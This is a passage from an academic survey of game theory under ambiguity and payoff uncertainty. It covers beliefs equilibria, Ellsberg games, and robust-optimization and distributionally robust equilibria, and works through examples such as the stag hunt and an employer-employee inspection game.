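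B₁ ⊆ R₂(B₂) and B₂ ⊆ R₁(B₁).

Every distribution a player considers possible must therefore be a best response for the opponent. If each set contains one distribution, this condition defines a Nash equilibrium. Lo proves that the players' sets of priors satisfy it if each player knows the other's payoffs and set of priors, and knows that the other is rational. These are essentially the conditions that Aumann and Brandenburger found sufficient for Nash equilibrium with two players.

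The condition allows little doubt in the stag hunt. Suppose the first hunter thinks that the second will hunt stag with a probability between 0.8 and 1. Stag is then worth 3.2 and is the first hunter's only best response, so the second hunter must be certain that the first will hunt stag, and hunts stag too. The first hunter must then be certain that the second will hunt stag, which contradicts the range. The hunters can remain uncertain only if both ranges start at exactly 3/4, because Stag and Hare are then both worth 3 and neither hunter can work out what the other will do.

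A beliefs equilibrium can generally involve ambiguity only if some player has more than one best response. Lo proves that no ambiguity can remain in a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict, or in any game where repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves each player with one action.

### Beliefs that contain the truth

Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, requires less. His equilibrium gives each player a mixed strategy and a set of priors. The strategy must maximize the player's worst-case expected payoff over the set, and the set must include the strategies that the others actually use. Klibanoff compares such a player to a batter who knows that the pitcher cannot throw one kind of pitch but cannot assign probabilities to the rest.

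If every set contains one distribution, the result is again Nash equilibrium, and if every set contains all distributions, each player uses a security strategy. In the stag hunt, both hunters can hunt stag with ranges from 0.8 to 1, and both can hunt hare with any range that includes 0. But one hunter cannot be sure to hunt stag while the other is sure to hunt hare, because the stag hunter's range would have to include 0, which would make Stag worth nothing. Rationalizability allows this outcome, so Klibanoff's concept rules out more here.

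In other games it permits actions that are not rationalizable. Suppose Rowena chooses U or D and Colin chooses L or R, with Rowena's payoff first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| D | 0, 4 | 0, −100 |

U is better for Rowena whatever Colin does, so if he knows that she is rational, he chooses R. But R is very bad for him if she chooses D. Suppose his set of priors includes the truth, that she will certainly choose U, and also some distribution in which D has a probability above 1/53. Klibanoff describes Colin as choosing L, but a mixture is better for him. L guarantees him 0, while choosing L with probability 51/53 and R otherwise gives him 4/53 whatever Rowena does. This correction doesn't change the point of the example, since Colin still nearly always chooses L, which is not rationalizable.

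Klibanoff also proposes a stricter version in which players may consider only rationalizable play. Colin must then be certain of U, and he chooses R. Lo criticizes the original version by showing that, in a two-player game, people who are rational but completely ignorant of each other always satisfy it. He shows that the same is true of Dow and Werlang's equilibrium. Klibanoff sees this flexibility as an advantage, because the concept covers every degree of knowledge from ignorance to Nash equilibrium. He suggests that an experimenter could vary that knowledge by showing or hiding a record of the opponent's past games. Both are right, since the concept's breadth lets it fit complete strangers but also keeps it from predicting much about them.

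### Does a coin toss remove ambiguity?

Lo and Klibanoff both let players gain from randomizing. In one of Klibanoff's games, two friends, Ann and Bob, must meet without having agreed on a place. They get 2 each if both go to the beach, 1 each if both go to the park, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann has no idea what Bob will do. Going to either place guarantees her only 0. If she goes to the beach with probability 1/3 and to the park with probability 2/3, she expects 2/3 whichever place he picks. She therefore strictly prefers the mixture to either place. A player with a single prior never strictly prefers a mixture to all of its parts, because the value of the mixture is an average of their values.

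Randomizing helps because the beach does badly in one case and the park in the other. Klibanoff proves that a mixture of two equally valued strategies is better than both exactly when no single distribution in the player's set is the worst case for both. In the stag hunt, the worst distribution for hunting stag is the one that makes the other hunter most likely to hunt hare. It is also a worst case for hunting hare, which yields 3 either way, so a coin toss never helps, whatever the hunter's set of priors.

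Now suppose Ann gets a bonus of 1 whenever Bob goes to the beach, wherever she goes. With a single prior, she would ignore the bonus because it does not depend on her choice. If she has no idea what Bob will do, she changes her plan and goes to the park, because it now guarantees her 1 and putting any probability on the beach would lower that guarantee.

The case for treating a coin toss as protection against ambiguity comes from Raiffa's argument against Ellsberg's choices. In the two-urn version, he asked people what they would pay for the chance to name a color and win $100 if the ball drawn matched it. The answers clustered around $30 for the urn with known proportions and were typically much lower for the other. Raiffa then suggested drawing a ball from the unknown urn without looking at it and tossing a coin to decide which color to name. This gives a 1/2 chance of winning, so the unknown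 urn should be worth at least as much as the known one. Klibanoff finds the argument compelling but adds that it does not undermine Ellsberg's examples, in which people compare two fixed bets and have no color to choose.

The objection concerns the order of events. If the ball has already been drawn, the coin toss gives an even chance of winning whatever the ball's color. If the toss comes first, it leaves the person holding an ambiguous bet on one color. Suppose the share of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the utility of winning is 1. A person who thinks of the ball as already drawn values the plan at 0.5, while one who thinks of the coin as landing first may value it at only 0.3, the value of either bet alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory covers only the case in which the ball is already drawn.

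In a game, the order depends on whether a player thinks of the opponent as having already chosen. Lo interprets Klibanoff's players, and the players in his own model, as thinking this way. He interprets Dow and Werlang's players, who choose only single actions, as thinking of themselves as moving first. Nobody can observe which view a player holds, and Lo sees no compelling reason to assume either. Klibanoff, agreeing with Raiffa, answers that the order should not matter because the coin and the ball are physically independent.

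A player may also want to back out once the coin has landed. In the earlier game, with weights of 0.3 on each of Colin's actions, Rowena can toss a coin between A and B and expect 5. If the coin picks A, which is worth 3 to her, she would rather play C, which is worth 4. Klibanoff relies on Mark Machina's argument that someone who has already borne the risk of the other result need not evaluate the remaining choice afresh. Failing that, he suggests that she give binding instructions to an agent. The second reply seems safer, but it limits the argument to players who can commit themselves.

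Whether a player can choose an action that a mixture dominates depends on how this dispute is resolved. If a mixture earns more than C against every action of the opponent, it also earns more under every distribution in the player's set, including the one that is worst for the mixture. C's lowest value is therefore below the mixture's. If the coin toss counts as protection, no set of priors can justify C, and Lo and Klibanoff both prove that the rationalizable actions are then the same as for players with single priors. If it does not count, Rowena can choose C. The beliefs in that example also satisfy Lo's condition, because C is her only best response, Colin is certain she will choose it, and he is then indifferent between L and R.

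### Why one two-player game reveals nothing

Lo's main result is that every beliefs equilibrium of a two-player game contains a Nash equilibrium that supports the same choices. In the proof, the first player plays against Nature, which picks a distribution from the player's set B₁ to minimize the player's expected payoff.

Let v be the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee against every distribution in B₁. Expected payoffs are linear in the strategy and in the distribution, and the sets of strategies and distributions are both convex. By the minimax theorem, B₁ therefore contains a distribution b₁ against which no strategy earns more than v. Any strategy the player might choose in the beliefs equilibrium earns at least v against every distribution in B₁, so it earns exactly v against b₁ and is a best response to b₁ as well as to the whole set.

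The same argument gives a harshest distribution b₂ in the second player's set. By the definition of a beliefs equilibrium, b₁ is one of the second player's best responses to B₂, so it is also a best response to b₂. Similarly, b₂ is a best response to b₁. So b₁ and b₂ form a Nash equilibrium, and every choice the ambiguity-averse players might make is a best response in it.

In the meeting game, suppose Ann knows nothing about what Bob will do, while Bob is certain that she will go to the beach with probability 1/3. This is a beliefs equilibrium, because that mixture is her only best response and it leaves him indifferent between the two places. The worst distribution for Ann is that Bob goes to the beach with probability 1/3, since both places are then worth 2/3 to her. Together with Bob's belief, this distribution forms the mixed Nash equilibrium. An observer who finds one friend at the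 beach and the other in the park cannot tell whether either was averse to ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion does not make the players better off either. In any Nash equilibrium contained in a beliefs equilibrium, each player expects at least as much as in the beliefs equilibrium.

The result is limited to a single game, and an observer who sees related games may learn more. If Ann switches to the park for good after the bonus is introduced, that is some evidence that she dislikes ambiguity. Side bets on Bob's choice would be better evidence. The result also holds only if the coin toss counts as protection, as Rowena's choice of C shows. Lo extends it to many other attitudes to ambiguity, but only if averaging two equally good strategies never makes a player worse off, which excludes players who like ambiguity. Finally, the result depends on what the players know about each other. In Klibanoff's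 example, Colin's doubts about a dominated action change his choice.

### A third player

With more than two players, Lo's theorem still gives a single prior for each player, but the priors need not agree. Lo illustrates the consequences with a prisoner's dilemma in which Nature chooses X or Y. Each prisoner gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 1, and the defector's payoff depends on Nature's choice. The first prisoner gets 10 for defecting alone under X and 0 under Y, while the second gets 0 under X and 10 under Y.

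Suppose both prisoners think that the probability of X is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the second prisoner cooperates, defecting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the first, whose worst case is that X has probability 0.3. If the first cooperates, defecting is also worth 3 to the second, whose worst case is that X has probability 0.7. Cooperating is worth 4 to each, so they both cooperate.

No single shared prior gives this result. If both prisoners assign probability q to X, the first cooperates only if 10q ≤ 4, so q ≤ 0.4, and the second only if 10(1 − q) ≤ 4, so q ≥ 0.6. No q meets both conditions, so at least one prisoner prefers to defect. The other then defects too, since defecting against a defector gives a payoff of 2 rather than 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash outcome, and ambiguity raises each prisoner's payoff from 2 to 4.

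In effect, defection is a bet on X for one prisoner and on Y for the other. People who agree on the odds cannot both dislike their side of this bet, but people averse to ambiguity can. An observer who sees them cooperate can therefore reject the hypothesis that they maximize expected payoff with a common prior, but not the hypothesis that they do so with different priors, because prisoners certain of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively would also cooperate.

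Nature has no stake in the game, so Lo's example is also a two-person game with ambiguous payoffs. Ambiguity about payoffs can make beliefs about actions ambiguous too. In *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, players know one another's strategies, but each strategy depends on a private signal whose distribution is ambiguous, so the actions are also ambiguous. Ambiguity about payoffs alone gives only a tiny share of the players a dominant action, but the other players do not know how large that share is, and their doubts about one another amplify the effect.

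### Choosing to be unpredictable

In the Ellsberg games of Frank Riedel and Linda Sass, players can create ambiguity on purpose, whereas in the models so far they have only faced it. A player may base an action on a draw from an urn with unknown proportions, as well as on a die or a roulette wheel (Sass 2013, *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*). For example, an urn might hold 100 balls, between 30 and 50 of them red, and the player might choose heads if the ball drawn is red. The player must not know the urn's contents any better than the opponents do, so Sass imagines that a trustworthy laboratory prepares the urn and reports the draw.

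In the simple form of Ellsberg equilibrium, a strategy is a closed, convex set of distributions over the player's own actions. Each player's payoff is the lowest expected payoff over every combination of distributions from all the players' sets. In equilibrium, no player can raise this payoff by switching to a different set. An ordinary mixed strategy is a set with one member, and every Nash equilibrium is also an Ellsberg equilibrium.

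An ambiguity-averse player gains nothing directly from using an urn, because he would do equally well by playing the worst distribution in its set. Any benefit must come from the urn's effect on the other players. Hunters gain little from urns in the stag hunt. Both can use urns that make the probability of Stag at least 3/4 but otherwise unknown, but each then has a worst-case expected payoff of only 3, the same as from hunting a hare.

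The urn can change the outcome when a third player uses it. Suppose that in Lo's game a mediator chooses between X and Y and does not care which. If the mediator tosses a fair coin, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 to each prisoner, and both defect. If he draws from an urn with between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100, and picks X when the ball is red, both cooperate. He cannot get both to cooperate by using odds that the prisoners know. Sass analyzes a similar mediated prisoner's dilemma, as well as a peace negotiation in which the only Nash equilibrium leads to war, but a peaceful equilibrium exists when ambiguous strategies are allowed.

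The example works only if the mediator cannot learn the urn's composition and the prisoners believe the stated range without forming a single estimate within it. These conditions are demanding, and such a device is rare outside a laboratory. Formenti excludes this interpretation and, like Marinacci, places ambiguity in the players' conjectures. Those conjectures depend on things outside the description of the game, such as past experience, conversation before play and cultural norms.

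### Known strategies with unknown odds

Bade (2007), in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria*, takes an intermediate approach in which players can base their actions on events about which people have only subjective opinions. For example, a professor might set an exam on topic A if her basil plant has grown more than 300 leaves by the end of term. Her students may know this rule and still be unable to assign a probability to topic A. An ambiguous act equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with such strategies, so the players are right about one another's plans and remain uncertain only about the events.

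Bade adds two restrictions so that the new strategies introduce only ambiguity. The players' events must be independent, so that players cannot coordinate on the weather, for example. The players must also agree about which events are impossible, though they may disagree about how likely the others are.

For two players, Bade proves, without assuming the maxmin rule, that the actions that may occur in an ambiguous act equilibrium are exactly those that may occur in some Nash equilibrium. Her proof requires that a coin toss between two equally good strategies be at least as good as either, and that players prefer a strategy that is never worse than another and better in some possible event. These conditions imply that no mixture dominates the actions a player uses, given the actions the opponent may take. A player who uses undominated actions behaves like someone with a single prior that gives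 positive probability to each action the opponent may take. The two players' single priors form a Nash equilibrium with the same actions.

The second requirement matters, because the maxmin rule can violate it. Bade's example is the following game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 11, 0 | 0, 1 |

Colin chooses Left if some event happens, and Rowena thinks its probability is between 0 and 1/2. The worst case for her is that it does not happen. Top and Bottom are then both worth 0, so she is willing to toss a fair coin between them. This makes Colin indifferent, and all four outcomes are possible. In a Nash equilibrium, Rowena would never choose Top if Colin sometimes chose Left, because Bottom would be strictly better.

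Lo's theorem holds in this game. In the Nash equilibrium it identifies, Rowena is certain that Colin will play Right, but Left is also a best response for him, so his choice of Left does not contradict the theorem. Bade uses a stricter test, which requires the Nash players to use the same actions, and by that test ambiguity does show in this game. She restores the equivalence by excluding equilibria in which a player could switch to a strategy that is never worse and sometimes better. This seems reasonable here, since Rowena has no good reason to choose Top.

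Bade compares only which actions can occur, not how often, because a strategy tied to an ambiguous event implies no definite frequency. With three players, she finds the same kind of exception as Lo. One player ties his choice to an event whose probability the other two put between 1/4 and 3/4, and those two then choose actions that no Nash equilibrium allows. Bade cautiously concludes that, with more than two players, agreement about which events are impossible is too weak a substitute for a common prior, since players with different single priors would satisfy it too.

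She also argues that the concepts of Klibanoff, Marinacci, and Dow and Werlang differ from Nash equilibrium mainly because their players disagree about what is possible. She proves that, with two players, every equilibrium in Klibanoff's sense matches one between expected-utility players who may disagree in this way. For example, Colin chooses between L and R as if Rowena would choose D with probability 1/53, while she is certain that she will not. If an economist then sees her choose D, it is unclear whether this contradicts the equilibrium, because Rowena considered D impossible but Colin did not.

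## Robust games: the worst case over unknown payoffs

In Lo's prisoner's dilemma, the ambiguity concerns Nature's choice, which affects the payoffs, and each prisoner can still predict what the other will do. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas developed a general theory of such games in *Robust game theory* (2006). Their players know which payoffs are possible but have no probability distribution over them, and each judges a strategy by its lowest expected payoff over the possibilities. An equilibrium among such players is called a robust-optimization equilibrium, after robust optimization, a branch of operations research that seeks decisions that work acceptably for every value of the data within given limits.

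*Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) presents its equilibrium condition alongside those of Nash and Harsanyi. Let P be a table of payoffs, x₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i, and πᵢ(P; u, x₋ᵢ) player i's expected payoff from the mixed strategy u. If nobody has private information, player i's equilibrium strategy is a u that maximizes the following.

| Equilibrium | What player i maximizes | What player i knows about payoffs |
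|---|---|---|
| Nash | πᵢ(P; u, x₋ᵢ) | The table P |
| Bayesian Nash | The average of πᵢ(P; u, x₋ᵢ) under the distribution Q | The distribution Q of P |
| Robust-optimization | The minimum of πᵢ(P; u, x₋ᵢ) over all P in U | The set U of possible tables |

The others' strategies, x₋ᵢ, appear in the same place in all three rows. A robust player takes them as given, as a Nash player does. The model therefore addresses payoff uncertainty but not strategic uncertainty.

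Aghassi and Bertsimas justify combining worst cases with equilibrium by assuming common knowledge of the set U and of the fact that everyone judges strategies by their worst case over it. Each player can then reproduce the others' reasoning and anticipate their strategies, so nobody has to assume that the others will be hostile. This argument is as good as the corresponding one for Nash equilibrium and has the same gap, because players with common knowledge of how everyone reasons may still not know which equilibrium to expect.

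The stag hunt shows that robust games address uncertainty about payoffs but not about what other players will do. Suppose hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter and hunting stag alone is worth 0. Neither hunter knows the value of a hare, which may be anything from 2 to 5, so both assume the worst case and count it as 2. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both robust equilibria, and the theory does not choose between them. Assuming the worst case also makes the hunters more willing to hunt stag, because it lowers the value they place on a hare without making them more cautious about each other. Stag is now a best response if the other hunter is at least 1/2 likely to hunt stag, compared with 3/4 when a hare is known to be worth 3.

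### Ex post equilibrium

Ex post equilibrium is an older approach that needs no distribution over payoffs. Each player's strategy must be a best response whatever the unknown payoffs turn out to be. Crespi and colleagues trace the concept to Holmström and Myerson, who defined it in 1983 under another name, and to Crémer and McLean, who applied it to auctions in 1985. Economists often use it in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for auctions and similar institutions, because the designer seldom knows what the participants believe about one another.

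Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium. If a strategy does at least as well as every alternative under each payoff table in U, then its lowest payoff over U is at least as high as theirs. The converse is false. When a hare may be worth anything from 2 to 5, hunting stag together is a robust equilibrium but not an ex post one, because a hunter who learned that a hare was worth 5 would want to switch. Both hunting hare is an ex post equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare is worth at least 2.

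An ex post equilibrium may not exist, but Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that every finite game with a bounded set of possible payoffs has a robust-optimization equilibrium. A game between an employer and an employee illustrates the difference.

### The inspection game

The employee decides whether to work or shirk, and the employer decides whether to inspect. The wage is 10, and the employer withholds it only after catching the employee shirking. Work produces output worth 15 to the employer and costs the employee g in effort. An inspection costs the employer h. The job and the method of inspection are new, so the two parties know only that g and h are each between 4 and 6. The employee's payoff comes first in each cell.

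| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 − g, 5 − h | 10 − g, 5 |
| Shirk | 0, −h | 10, −10 |

Suppose the employer inspects with probability y and the employee shirks with probability x. Shirking has an expected payoff of 10(1 − y), and working pays 4 in the worst case, when effort costs 6, so the employee is indifferent at y = 0.6. An inspection saves the employer 10x on average and costs 6 in the worst case, so the employer is indifferent at x = 0.6. In the robust-optimization equilibrium, the employee therefore shirks with probability 0.6 and the employer inspects with probability 0.6.

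If both parties knew that g and h were 5, the midpoint of the range, or shared any distribution under which each cost averages 5, both probabilities would be 0.5. The ambiguity therefore leads to more inspections and more shirking, and lowers average output from 7.5 to 6. The employee's fear of a high effort cost makes shirking more tempting, so the employer has to inspect more often to keep the employee indifferent. Similarly, the employer's fear of expensive inspections lets the employee shirk more.

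The game has no ex post equilibrium. If the employee certainly works, the employer saves money by not inspecting, and the employee then prefers to shirk. If the employee certainly shirks, the employer inspects, and the employee then prefers to work. This is true for every cost g from 4 to 6, so both players would have to randomize. But the employee is willing to randomize only if y equals g/10, and no single y satisfies this for every g in that range.

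### Why an equilibrium exists, and how to find one

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which Nash also used. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set a subset of that set. If the assigned subsets are non-empty and convex and the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own assigned subset. Here the points are strategy combinations and the rule assigns to each one the players' best responses to it, so such a point is an equilibrium.

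The only new step is to show that robust best responses form a convex set. For any fixed payoff table, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own mixed strategy. The worst-case payoff is the lowest of these linear functions at each strategy, so it is concave, and any mixture of two best strategies is also best. Because U is bounded, the worst-case payoff is finite and continuous in everyone's strategies, so the other conditions hold.

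To calculate an equilibrium, suppose that finitely many linear inequalities define U, as they do when each cost lies in a range. The expected payoff is linear in the payoffs, so its minimum occurs at one of the corners of U, which we can call P¹ to Pᴷ. Player i then looks for the strategy u and the largest number z such that

z ≤ πᵢ(Pᵏ; u, x₋ᵢ) for every corner k.

This is a linear program, and the duality theorem for such programs tells us when u is optimal. There must be weights λ₁ to λ_K, non-negative and summing to 1, such that no action a has a weighted average payoff above z:

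Σ λₖ · πᵢ(Pᵏ; a, x₋ᵢ) ≤ z for every action a.

The conditions for all the players together form a system of equations and inequalities. The system is multilinear, meaning it contains products of different unknowns, such as two players' probabilities, but no unknown multiplied by itself. Dropping the auxiliary variables z and λ from its solutions gives exactly the robust-optimization equilibria.

The weights λ form a probability distribution over payoff tables, and u is a best response to that distribution. An observer could therefore mistake a robust player for a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, as in Lo's theorem about beliefs over actions. In the inspection game, each player's weights are all on a cost of 6, so a common prior would explain their play, which it could not do in Lo's prisoner's dilemma.

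A robust game cannot in general be solved by writing the worst-case payoff in each cell and finding a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. This method works in the inspection game because a cost of 6 is the worst case for every strategy, but *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) gives an example where it fails. One player chooses U or D and the other chooses L or R. Under one payoff table, both players get 1 if they choose U and L or D and R, and 0 otherwise. Under the other table, the winning combinations are reversed. The probability of the first table is known only to be between 0.3 and 0.7. Against L, U and D each have a worst-case value of 0.3, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 because exactly one of them wins under each table. A table of worst cases would wrongly value the coin toss at 0.3.

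Gangwani and Sinha also show that, for the games they study, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Finding an exact equilibrium is in the complexity class FIXP even with two players, and the programs that find one are no longer linear. Large games therefore need approximate methods. *Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibria via Variational Inequalities* (Alizadeh, Farsi and Jalilzadeh, 2025) proves that one such method, a gradient algorithm, converges.

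### Is the worst case too cautious?

The robust equilibrium of the inspection game depends only on the highest possible costs. If the players add to the set a far-fetched scenario in which each cost is 9, both probabilities rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that this attitude may look paranoid, since the player acts as if Nature picked the payoffs out of spite.

They reply by making the size of the set adjustable. Each player has a best guess about the unknown payoffs and a level of uncertainty δ, and the set shrinks from its full size at δ = 1 to the guess alone at δ = 0. In the inspection game with a best guess of 5, the costs range from 5 − δ to 5 + δ, and both probabilities are 0.5 + 0.1δ. The probabilities therefore fall smoothly to their Nash equilibrium value of 0.5 as δ falls to 0. Crespi and colleagues prove that robust equilibria converge in this way under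 certain conditions on the payoffs. The adjustment helps, but δ, like a set of priors, reflects both how much a player knows and how cautious the player is.

Crespi and colleagues also prove that every robust-optimization equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, in which the players' best guesses are correct. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Here ε is the opportunity cost of uncertainty, the extra payoff a player could get by becoming less uncertain while the others' actions stayed the same.

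Suppose both costs in the inspection game are really 5. Against an inspection rate of 0.6, the employee's robust strategy earns 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, while always working would earn 5. Against a shirking rate of 0.6, the employer's robust strategy earns −3.4, while always inspecting would earn −3. The employee loses 0.6 and the employer 0.4 by playing robustly, so the robust equilibrium is a 0.6-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game. Guarding against unknown costs gives a reason for behaviour that otherwise looks like a mistake.

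Conversely, for any ε-Nash equilibrium, some set of possible payoffs makes it a robust-optimization equilibrium. Doubts about the cost of effort raise the inspection rate above 0.5, for example, and doubts about how pleasant shirking is would lower it. A theorist who can choose the set freely can therefore explain any ε-Nash equilibrium. Boff and Werlang found the same problem with uncertainty aversion in Cournot's model. Crespi and colleagues answer that any particular set is usually consistent with only some of the ε-Nash equilibria. That makes the theory testable, but only if the theorist has evidence about the set besides the behaviour the theory is meant to explain.

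Even a simple set of possible payoffs can give a game more equilibria. Crespi and colleagues build a duopoly with one symmetric Nash equilibrium whose robust version has several equilibria, including some in which the two firms produce different amounts. A simpler example shows how the extra equilibria arise. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each firm's price is 12 minus either twice its own output or the sum of both firms' outputs, but neither knows which. The first formula is the worst case for a firm that produces more than its rival, and the second for a firm that produces less. If the rival makes between 3 and 4 units, the firm therefore maximizes its worst-case profit by matching that output exactly. Every common output from 3 to 4 is an equilibrium, whereas there is only one equilibrium if the firms know which formula applies.

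Some of the caution also comes from the decision rule. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), players again know only what is possible, but each minimizes the largest shortfall from the payoff they could have obtained with full knowledge. If the employer and the employee applied this rule to the unknown costs, each would randomize with probability 0.5, the same probability as at the midpoint.

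### Players who know something about the distribution

Players often know more than the range of possible payoffs. An employer may know the average cost of inspections at similar firms without knowing how much it varies. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) models such players with an ambiguity set, a set of distributions over payoff tables that fit what the players know. Each player guards against the worst distribution in the set, and all players know the set and one another's attitudes to risk.

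Loizou's players can also be risk-averse. They judge a strategy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share ε of cases. A player with ε = 1 averages over all cases and is risk-neutral, and a smaller ε means more risk aversion. With ε = 1, the model reduces to Nash's if the ambiguity set contains all distributions with one given average payoff table, to Harsanyi's if it contains one distribution, and to Aghassi and Bertsimas's if the players know only that the average table lies in the set U.

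In the inspection game, the shirking and inspection rates depend on what the players know as follows.

| What both players know about each cost | Rule | Probability of shirking and of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Its average is 5 | Risk-neutral | 0.5 |
| It is between 4 and 6, and its average is 5 | CVaR of the worst 80% of cases | 0.525 |
| Its average is between 4.5 and 5.5 | Risk-neutral | 0.55 |
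| It is between 4 and 6 | Worst case | 0.6 |

In the second row, the worst distribution puts the cost at 4 or 6 with equal probability. The worst 80% of cases then have an average cost of 5.25, which gives 0.525. If the players considered only the worst half of cases, the average would be 6 and the result would be the same as with no distribution.

Because utilities already reflect attitudes to risk, this second adjustment makes most sense when the payoffs are amounts of money. Gangwani and Sinha point out that each risk measure in the large family called coherent, which includes CVaR, is equivalent to taking the worst expected payoff over some set of distributions. The same behaviour can therefore come from a dislike of risk or from distrust of the distribution. They prefer to derive the set from a risk measure because a set based on distance from the data mixes a player's preferences with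 statistical uncertainty. But their sets contain only distributions over payoffs already in the data, so players would ignore an inspection cost of 6 if none had been recorded.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) stresses that all these protections hold only if the truth lies in the set. If the players in the third row of the table are wrong and effort costs 5.8 on average, an employee who works earns 4.2 instead of the guaranteed 4.5.

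### Private information and sets of priors

So far neither player has had private information. Crespi and colleagues distinguish ignorance that comes from others' private information, such as an oligopolist's ignorance of its competitors' costs, from ignorance that does not, such as its ignorance of the demand function. Aghassi and Bertsimas's model also covers private information. Each type of player guards against the worst case consistent with what that type knows.

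Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, stay closer to Harsanyi. They accept that one list of possible states can describe everything the players don't know, but replace the common prior with a set of priors for each player. They argue that a single prior does not distinguish risk from ambiguity, and that even players who can assign probabilities to their own payoffs may be unable to do so for what others are thinking. After receiving private information, each player updates the priors, keeps some or all of the resulting posteriors, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

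Kajii and Ui define two kinds of equilibrium, since randomizing may protect against ambiguity. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomize and can gain from it. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player picks a single action, and the mixed strategies describe only what the other players expect. Kajii and Ui prove that both kinds always exist in finite games, again using Kakutani's theorem.

One of their examples works as a variant of the stag hunt. The second hunter gets 3 from a joint stag hunt, 0 from hunting stag alone and 1 from hunting hare. With probability 1/2 the first hunter is keen, meaning he prefers to hunt stag whatever the second hunter does. Otherwise he wants to match the second hunter's choice. Only he knows whether he is keen. The second hunter then observes one of two signals, A or B. The signals are equally likely if the first hunter is not keen, but if he is keen, nobody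 knows how likely each one is.

Suppose a first hunter who is not keen hunts hare. A second hunter who observes A considers the possibility that A never occurs when the first is keen. In that case the first is certainly hunting hare, so Stag is worth 0 and the second hunter chooses Hare. The same reasoning applies after B. A first hunter who is not keen then does best to hunt hare, so this is an equilibrium.

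No single prior in the set supports this equilibrium. If A occurs at least half the time when the first hunter is keen, a second hunter who observes A believes the first is keen with probability at least 1/2. Stag is then worth at least 1.5, so the second hunter should choose it. If A occurs less than half the time, the same argument applies to B. Lo's theorem, under which ambiguity has no observable effect in a single two-player game, does not extend to this one because the second hunter's worst prior changes with the signal. The two worst cases cannot both hold, since a keen hunter must produce one signal or the other. If the second hunter instead kept only the priors under which the observed signal was most likely, Stag would be worth 2 after either signal, and the equilibrium would disappear.

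Ambiguity about payoffs spreads to actions here, as it does in a global game with ambiguous signals. In another of Kajii and Ui's examples, a player who faces no ambiguity about payoffs changes his action only because he expects another player to be pessimistic.

### Revised attitudes to risk, and imprecise patience

A cautious player may no longer prefer their original plan after learning private information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) studies players who share a common prior, judge losses by coherent risk measures, and revise those measures to avoid this inconsistency. The revised measure depends on the original one, the player's type and the players' planned strategies. Liu proves that if the planned strategies are an equilibrium after the players learn their types, they were also an equilibrium beforehand. The converse requires a further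 condition on how each type ranks the strategies.

Liu also argues that risk aversion can have the same effect as beliefs that no common prior could produce. In the breakfast version of the stag hunt, where ordinary hunters hunt stag and hungry ones hunt hare, an ordinary hunter thinks the other is ordinary with probability 7/8, and a hungry hunter thinks so with probability 1/2. If both judge Stag by its average payoff in the worst half of cases, the ordinary hunter values it at 3, as if the probability were 3/4, and the hungry hunter values it at 0, as if the other were certainly hungry. No common prior could produce both of these beliefs. If a hungry hunter is sure that the other is hungry too, the prior must give a mixed pair probability zero, so an ordinary hunter would be sure that the other is ordinary instead of giving this probability 3/4.

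Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, define robustness without reference to the worst case. They call an equilibrium robust if it stays the same under every sufficiently small change in the payoffs. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are robust in this sense, because the hare's value stays between 0 and 4 after a small change. The mixed equilibrium is not, because its probability of 3/4 changes with the hare's value.

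Neyman's *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) also looks at small errors, but in games with many stages, where today's actions affect both current payoffs and the situation the players face tomorrow. The uncertainty is about how much weight players give to the future. In climate policy, for example, each country's willingness to cut emissions depends on its own discount rate and those of other countries, and nobody knows these rates exactly. Neyman calls strategies robust if they are approximately optimal for every discounting scheme in a small range and give nearly the same payoffs across that range.

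Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has robust strategies in this sense. These strategies may have to depend on past play even when the current state contains everything relevant to the future. When events have favoured one discounting scheme, the player can adjust later choices to protect the results under the others. Neyman also proves that every finite two-player game, zero-sum or not, has a robust equilibrium. Whether every finite game with three or more players has one is still an open problem, unless a mediator can send the players private recommendations during the game.

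## Robustness to opponents who stray from equilibrium

In a robust game, each player assumes the worst about the payoffs but takes the others' strategies as given. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025), players know the payoffs but worry that the others will not quite follow their equilibrium strategies. An opponent might be careless, miscalculate or misunderstand the game, and usually nobody can model all of these causes together. Each player therefore guards against any play by the others that is close enough to the equilibrium.

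For two players, let p₁ and p₂ be their strategies, and let B(p₂, e) contain every probability distribution over the second player's actions within distance e of p₂. The strategies form a strategically robust equilibrium if p₁ maximizes

min U₁(p₁, q) over all q in B(p₂, e),

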